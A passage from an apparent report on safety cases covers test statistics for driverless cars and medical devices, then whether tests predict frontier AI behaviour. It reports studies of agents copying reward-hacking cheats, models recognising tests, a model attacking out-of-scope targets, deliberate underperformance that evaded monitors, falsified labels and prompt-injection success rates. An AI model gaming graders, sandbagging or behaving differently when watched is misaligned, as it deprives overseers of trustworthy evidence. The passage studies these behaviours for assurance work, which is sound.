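How well good behaviour carries over to new situations therefore depends on the training method, and it remains hard to predict. Kutasov and colleagues found that when a model is trained on cases similar to the test, its improvement may not carry over to very different situations. Some other methods worked better, but the researchers do not fully understand why, and they ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models. They also say their audits cannot rule out situations in which a model would take catastrophic action. A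 developer can cite its training as a reason to expect good behaviour, but it has to support the claim with tests in situations unlike those in training.

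## How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Tests of the finished component have to support the failure rate claimed in its safety case. In the previous section, a claim of one error in a million required three million clean samples. That figure comes from a short calculation that engineers can apply to any system whose failures they can count.

### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. It succeeds in a single trial with probability 1 − p, and in n trials in a row with probability

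(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers want a test that a component as bad as p would probably not pass. For 95% confidence they choose n so that this probability is 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence the requirement rises to 4.6/p.

The pedestrian detector in the driverless car may miss at most 8 people in 10,000 encounters, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 3,750 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 10,000 hours of ordinary driving, that would take 37.5 million hours. With a driver as backup, the limit is 8 in 100, and 36 encounters without a miss are enough.

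"95% confidence" here means that a detector as bad as the limit or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the detector is good enough, because that probability also depends on how plausible a good detector was before the test.

A test can still succeed after a failure, but it has to be longer.

| Misses during the test | Encounters needed | For a limit of 8 in 10,000 |
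|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 3,750 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 5,930 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 7,870 |
| 5 | 10.5/p | 13,100 |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 21,200 |

The team has to choose its row before testing starts, because extending the test after every miss until the numbers look acceptable gives a bad detector several chances to pass. The component also has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. A detector that misses 4 people in 10,000, half the permitted number, will get through 3,750 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. One that misses a tenth of the permitted number will do so 74% of the time.

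The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the testers notice every failure and that the component does not change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. A team that retrains its detector after a miss therefore has to restart its count of failure-free trials, or argue that the new version is no worse. All these conditions are harder to meet for a frontier model, whose users and uses keep changing.

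It is easy to overestimate how independent tests are. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines an assessor who suspects that the result of one test tends to repeat in the next. As the failure-free run grows, this assessor's confidence eventually falls, because tests whose results repeat would also produce a very long run without failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect.

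### Rates that testing cannot reach

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing a system against that limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

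When software teams repeatedly test a program and fix the faults they find, large faults show up early, and each later fault takes longer to find and matters less. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA extrapolated from this kind of improvement, using data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability that a flight control system needs, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military command system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made the expected time to the next failure only 3.7 times longer.

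Road deaths are more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, but still too rare to check by test driving before release. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving without a break at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die at the American rate.

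Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary code, so the limit applies even to components whose internals can be explained. But an opaque component lacks much of the code-based evidence that aviation uses instead of a measured failure rate, so its safety case depends more on the tests.

### What evidence from before the test can add

A Bayesian calculation starts from how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, which statisticians call the prior, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini show how little this helps someone with no relevant knowledge. After t hours without a failure, such a person should put the chance of surviving another s hours at

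t / (t + s)

The chance of surviving as long again is therefore one half, so a system needs a billion hours of failure-free testing to have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failure. A good development record also gives limited assurance. If a company's method has succeeded on all n earlier products, the same reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next, which is 90% after eight successes out of eight.

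A stronger prior would shorten the test, but engineers can seldom justify a probability for every possible failure rate. If they choose a prior distribution for convenience, they add assumptions nobody has defended, and with few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers specify only a belief they can defend, then use the prior consistent with that belief that gives the least favourable result.

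Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to the RAND example. Suppose a company is 90% confident, before any road test, that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. It wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% of belief on a death rate just above the human one, where a clean record takes longest to rule it out. The odds in favour of the cars start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to shrink the doubt by a factor of 2.1. A run of n miles without a death shrinks it by a factor of about e^(pn), where p is the human death rate per mile. This gives

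n ≈ ln(2.1) / p ≈ 69 million miles

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the company is only 10% confident at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, so the requirement becomes 476 million miles. The method therefore requires fewer miles when the evidence from before the test is strong and more when it is weak.

No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a lower death rate than the one the company named at the start, because its prior includes no belief about any lower rate. A death also raises the number of miles needed. After one, the company with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, whereas a conventional Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 1.15 billion. A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Salako and Muhammad work out the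 least favourable prior for predicting that the next m demands will all succeed, which differs from the least favourable prior for a limit on the failure rate.

The claim then depends on the grounds for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional means and consult the record of similar systems. A reviewer should be much more sceptical of 90% confidence in a neural network alone, since there is little history of similar networks meeting such a target.

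### Four ways to reduce the testing

Developers can test a car over far more miles in simulation than on roads. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the American robotaxi company Waymo had logged over 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted as road miles, 10 billion without a death would support a claim that the death rate is about 36 times lower than that of human drivers. But if a simulator never produces glare from a wet road, no amount of simulated driving will reveal that a detector fails in such glare. Engineers can check the simulator by replaying real encounters in it and comparing the results, but they have few real examples of the rare failures that matter most.

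**Scenario sampling** skips the uneventful driving. Engineers can stage 3,750 encounters on a track instead of waiting 37.5 million hours for them, and can stage more of the difficult ones. They then weight the results by the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose the detector misses 9 pedestrians in 3,000 encounters in low sun and 1 in 3,000 in other light. If low sun accounts for 5% of real encounters, the overall miss rate is

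0.05 × 0.30% + 0.95 × 0.033% = 0.047%

which is within the driverless limit of 0.08%. If low sun accounts for 20%, the rate is 0.087% and the detector fails. The test results are the same in both cases, so the safety case needs evidence for the profile as well as for the detector. It also has to show that a staged pedestrian is as hard to detect as a real one.

Near misses and minor crashes occur more often than deaths, so claims about them need less testing. Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support a claim about injuries. To infer the death rate from this, engineers have to assume that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for the new system as for human drivers. A car that brakes late for everyone will have many near misses, whereas one that occasionally fails to detect a person may have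 few before it kills someone. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a test driver takes over. Drivers may intervene less because the car has improved or because they have come to trust it.

**Redundancy** splits the target over several channels, so each can have a much higher failure rate. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper uses the term "approval trap" for the attempt to prove safety by driving the finished car. BMW instead measures the uncertainties in the parts and in the traffic, and combines them in a simulation of many random scenarios to estimate the risk of the whole system.

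Their simplified example has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Adding one to each count and two to the total, a standard correction for small samples, gives miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the same person. If they fail independently, that probability is

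p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000. Testing the car as a single unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the redundant design reduces the data by a factor of 100.

The saving depends almost entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves heavy spray that blinds two sensors at once. The car's failure rate then rises to about 1 in 9,000, ten times the estimate. The original 1,000 encounters had only a 10% chance of including such a case. BMW's framework has a separate step for analysing dependent failures, and a reviewer should spend more time on that step than on the individual miss rates.

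Butler and Finelli had raised this objection to programs written by separate teams. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely not reveal it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail too. Different types of sensor should share fewer weaknesses than programs written to the same specification, but a dark, partly hidden pedestrian in heavy rain may be hard for all of them.

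### Estimating what nobody has seen

ISO 21448 asks for an estimate of the risk from unknown scenarios, which engineers cannot sample deliberately. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from the 1940s and 1950s, uses the scenarios that appeared exactly once. If n samples contain N₁ such types, the chance that the next sample will be of a new type is about

N₁ / n

If one of the n samples is drawn at random and set aside, its type is new to the rest of the collection only if that type appeared once. The chance of this is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of types that appeared once. If 10,000 recorded encounters include 12 such types, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 0.12%.

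If the driverless car's detector missed the pedestrian in every new type of encounter, new types would cause 12 misses in 10,000, which is more than the limit of 8. If it handled two thirds of them correctly, the remaining misses would still use up half the limit. The estimate gives only the probability of meeting a new type, so engineers need separate evidence on how well the detector handles new types.

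The estimate also depends on how finely the team defines a type. Pedestrians with umbrellas may form one common type, but if the team also records the umbrella's colour, many encounters will be unique and the estimate will rise. The team should therefore settle the definitions before counting, and base them on differences that could affect the detector.

The number of rare types determines whether testing and fixing can work. Suppose two detectors each fail in 0.1% of encounters.

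| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failures | One type of encounter, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 types, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million |
| Failures expected in 10,000 encounters | 10 | 10 |
| Types that caused them | 1 | 10 |
| Failure rate after engineers fix every failure they saw | 0% | 0.09999% |

Both detectors produce the same number of failures in the test. Engineers can fix detector A completely, but the same effort leaves detector B almost unchanged, and its next 10,000 encounters will produce about ten different failures. The single-appearance count distinguishes the two detectors, since it is normally zero for A and about ten for B. A long list of closed defects is therefore weak evidence of safety if each defect was unique. The team behind detector B would do better to narrow its operating domain, add a sensor that fails in other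 situations, or change the training to improve many types at once.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have covered enough miles to compare some outcomes directly with those of human drivers. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of these crashes that people do not report.

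| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, against 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few events, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, which is still a large improvement. The figures also show why it is unsafe to assume that human drivers and automated systems have the same ratio of minor to serious crashes. Human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 that injure someone, while Waymo has one for about every 61. This difference favours Waymo, but a future system could have a higher proportion of serious crashes than human drivers do.

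An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Companies must report scrapes that human drivers ignore, so the three researchers read the crash reports and counted only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. These judgements are subjective, although at least two of the three had to agree on each case, and the mileage data still came from Waymo.

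Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and only Waymo adjusts for the districts where its cars drive, so neither is definitive.

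The main remaining dispute is about deaths. Waymo's mileage almost equals the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if the fleet has had no deaths. With one death, the required mileage rises to about 435 million. Waymo's table also combines deaths with serious injuries. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*.

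Critics also question the choice of average human drivers as the benchmark, since a robotaxi mostly replaces a professional. Because serious crashes are so rare, that choice can decide whether a robotaxi appears safer. The newsletter writer Andrew Miller quotes a report by Impact NYC that found Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects that finding. A comparison in City Journal puts Waymo and New York's drivers roughly level on fatal crashes, with a warning that the data are sparse.

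Waymo relies on its safety case before each release, not on the comparison, to show that its cars are safe enough. The miles also come from successive software versions. They are good evidence about the service people have used, but they are evidence about the next version only if Waymo can show that the update has made nothing worse.

### The retinal-screening trial

The maker of IDx-DR, a retinal-screening device, had a much easier claim to prove. In its trial, the device detected 87.4% of patients with the disease, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 91%, which is precise enough to judge a screening test. To show that the device misses fewer than one in 1,000 patients with the disease, the maker would have had to test 3,000 such patients without a miss. At the trial's rate of disease, that would have required about 12,400 participants instead of 900.

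The operational profile also affects how many of the device's warnings are right. In the trial, about 24% of the patients with complete results had the disease, and 73% of the patients the device flagged had it. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have the disease and the device is as accurate as it was in the trial. Of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 44 and wrongly flag about 100, so only about 30% of its warnings would be right. The clinic would need enough specialists to see the extra patients.

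A study outside the trial shows how much the result depends on the photographs and on the definition of a correct answer. Van der Heijden and colleagues (2018) tested a European version of the device on 1,415 people with type 2 diabetes in the Netherlands, but only 898 had photographs that both the experts and the device could grade. The device found 91% of the patients who needed referral according to one grading scale, and 68% according to another that the same experts applied to the same photographs.

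Later evidence concerns benefit more than accuracy. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, to either an immediate examination by the autonomous system or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. A device that misses one case in eight can therefore find more disease than a specialist whom most patients never visit. The trial does not establish the miss rate in children, and none of the original 900 participants were children.

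## Whether tests of a frontier model predict its behaviour in use

Failure-free testing depends on conditions such as independent trials that resemble real use. A pedestrian detector can come close to meeting these conditions, but a frontier model violates all of them to some degree and may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Software is inexpensive to test, but that only partly makes up for these problems.

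### Cheap tests and billions of uses

Testing a frontier model takes no track, car or driver, so a developer can run millions of trials. By the 3/p rule, three million trials without a failure show that the model fails at most once in a million uses. That rate still allows 1,000 failures in a billion uses, and people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. That many failures may be tolerable if they are rude replies, but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

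A single clean trial is also weaker evidence about a model than about a detector, because a model chooses its words partly at random and can give a harmful answer to a request it previously refused. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get round their refusal training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Frontier models are much larger and may refuse more consistently, but a developer cannot establish this by drawing one answer per prompt.

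### Users who change and users who attack

The test prompts have to match an operational profile that keeps changing, because people find new tasks for a model every week and developers connect it to new tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools. The rate of a typical kind varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI altered ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

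Small changes in wording can also change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. One rewording raised the rate to 19%. Testing only the original wording would have understated the risk from the reworded request by a factor of about 200,000.

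Attackers look for such wordings. Suppose one prompt in ten million always gets weapon instructions out of a model. Three million random prompts have a 74% chance of missing it, and the average failure rate is tiny, but an attacker who finds the prompt succeeds every time. Testers who use an operational profile assume that an input's frequency does not depend on whether the system fails on it, but attackers choose inputs because the system fails on them, so the average rate does not limit what they can obtain.

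A more useful measurement is how much effort a successful attack takes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

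A figure from testers' attacks on a model holds only for similar attackers, so the safety case has to describe the testers' skill, access and time. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, similarly treats a failed attempt to break a safeguard as evidence only if there are reasons to believe that the attackers were capable and motivated.

### Agents that pick up cheating from one another

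Developers increasingly run models in teams of agents that read one another's work, so one agent's failure can cause another to fail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. Vaid fixed the design and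 predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments covered six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
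| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In the networks, each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code, and Vaid planted one cheater. Three rounds after the first effects appeared, 30% of agents were cheating where honest agents stayed silent, and 12% where honest agents warned the others about the faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so the spread was not inevitable.

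Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In a separate test by OpenAI, agents found a simulated message board with improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. They still undermine a safety case that multiplies failure rates measured on single agents. If four agents each cheat 7% of the time and act independently, all four will cheat in about one task in 42,000. That rises to about one task in 17 if one agent cheats 7% of the time and each of the others then follows with a probability of 94%.

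Dependence also reduces how much a large test is worth. If n agents work in teams of m, and r is the correlation between the failures of two teammates, the test provides as much information about the failure rate as roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent agents. With 10,000 agents in teams of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 200. A developer that cannot justify a value for r should test whole teams and count each team as one trial.

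### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behaviour. A frontier model can reason about who is watching and what they want to see, so it may behave better in a test than in use, or worse if it concludes that nobody in a simulation can get hurt. A camera network may also respond differently on a test track, for example because the track has no parked cars, but it has no goal that a good result would serve, so it cannot use the difference to look safer than it is. Engineers can reduce that difference by making the track more like a street.

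One way to measure this awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 transcripts and 12 models. They calculated the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors. The results depend on the method. Questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another, and differences in which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

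Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the model recognises tests, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the rate at which a model identifies tests when asked directly as an upper limit, since a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

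For GPT-5.2, the two limits that Williams and colleagues measured are very far apart. In the table, "simulated use" means that the model wrote new replies to real conversations.

| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Written reasoning mentions an alignment test | Written reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
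| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, so a clean result counts only if the model did not recognise it. If the model recognises a share a of n clean tests, the limit that they support is no longer 3/n but

3 / (n(1 − a))

Suppose GPT-5.2 had passed 10,000 scheming tests without a failure, and that only those it did not recognise as tests count as evidence. If it recognised only the 26.8% it wrote about, 7,320 tests would count, enough to support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,440. If it recognised the 99.99% it identified when asked, only one test would count, which would support almost no claim about the failure rate.

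Awareness of being tested has become more visible in released models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected when it was being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, summarising the model's system card, report that the share of test runs in which it mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

The outside evaluator Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, according to the system card quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language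 Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model for this reason.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. OpenAI accepts that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding tasks and found 53% fewer serious flags for Astra. Excluding tasks in which either model mentioned a test raised the difference to about 57%. This check covers only awareness that a model writes down. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher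 than measured, as Transformer points out.

One disputed result shows how hard such tests are to interpret. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post, objects that the set-up was contrived and that in at least half the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI replies in its system card that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Even if OpenAI is right, Astra may have suspected a trap without writing that down.

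Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade using it. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it believed the targets were fake. That would be a weak defence in a safety case, because other companies' models have attacked real environments after wrongly calling them simulated.

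### Failures that are hard to see or grade

Engineers testing a braking system can see whether the car hits the dummy, but some failures of a frontier model appear much later, such as a security hole in code it wrote, and others need an expert to recognise them. In a simulated research task from Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have only a 16% chance of including at least one such failure. Counting these failures also requires the correct labels, which users who delegate the work usually don't have.

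Developers therefore use other models as graders. Suppose 10 replies in a million are harmful, and the grader catches 8 of them but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. People will have to read 108 flagged replies to find the 8 harmful ones, and they won't see the 2 that the grader missed. If a grader catches only a share s of failures, n replies with no confirmed failure provide about as much evidence as sn replies checked by a perfect grader. To estimate s, the developer needs examples of known failures, which are least likely to include the failures that graders miss.

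Vaid's study shows how much checking even a simple failure needs. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were cheats. After Vaid revised the detector, the figure was at least 99.4% in the next six experiments. These figures do not include cheats the detector missed, so readers also checked a random tenth of the unflagged submissions. The readers were language models and could have shared a blind spot.

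A grader for known failures will also miss types of failure that nobody has thought of. From GPT-5.1 onwards, ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that an open-ended automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour. Deliberate underperformance may be harder to find because it can look the same as an honest mistake from the outside.

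### Forecasting rare behaviour from the tail

A prompt that has not yet produced a harmful answer still has some probability of doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each test prompt and use the ten highest values to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. If p is the probability for the worst of n prompts, they find that

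−ln(−ln p)

rises roughly in a straight line with ln n. Writing p as 10⁻ᵏ makes the rule easier to apply, because each tenfold increase in n then multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose k is 4 for the worst of 100 prompts and 3 for the worst of 1,000. The factor is 0.75, so k should be 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 and about 1.7 for the worst of 100,000. The worst prompt in the largest set should therefore produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time, although the worst in the test did so only once in 1,000 attempts.

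Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst result from 90,000 such requests, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and they assumed that the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. A developer can use the method to estimate whether ordinary growth in use will expose a problem, but not to predict what an attacker who adapts to the model will find.

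Jones and colleagues saved computing time by mostly measuring the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which misses other wordings of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues remove that shortcut with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal signals to make harmful answers common, draw answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. With k answers, the estimate is

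(1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce answer x. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times more likely under the altered model, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would produce about one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but only on small models that gave single replies without extended reasoning. It requires access to the model's weights and still relies on a grader. The estimate will be too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

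### Tests built from real use

Williams and colleagues test a new model on real conversations with an earlier model instead of invented prompts. They cut each conversation after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the misbehaviour, which gives a forecast that OpenAI can check after release. As the earlier table shows, GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

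For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. Assuming that nothing would change was harder to beat. In the GPT-5.4 forecast, the simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better overall. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which it forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and ChatGPT's real software, which OpenAI can reduce.

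Outside researchers can use the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because their next step depends on files and networks that may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' responses. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so the simulation was less convincing than it had been for chat. OpenAI also builds tests from real incidents and recommends making them as long as real tasks, since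 some failures develop only over many steps.

Real conversations give little information about very rare events. A sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The conversations also come from people who were using an older model, so they will contain few attempts to use any ability that only the new model has.

### Testing whether the model is able

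If a model cannot cause a particular harm, developers can make a safety case without predicting whether it would try. UK AISI argued in 2024 that the models of the time were too weak to pose certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. It warned that safety cases for much more capable models might need other evidence. Other evidence is now needed for some hazards. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself.

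For other hazards, the test has to measure the most the model can do. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and someone may find a way round the refusal. According to a passage quoted in the post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes in some biology tests to get a cautious upper estimate. This correction does not help if the model attempts the task and fails on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect this. A low score also depends on the testers' tools and methods, and a user with better ones may get better results from the same model.

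## Monitors, fallbacks and human checks

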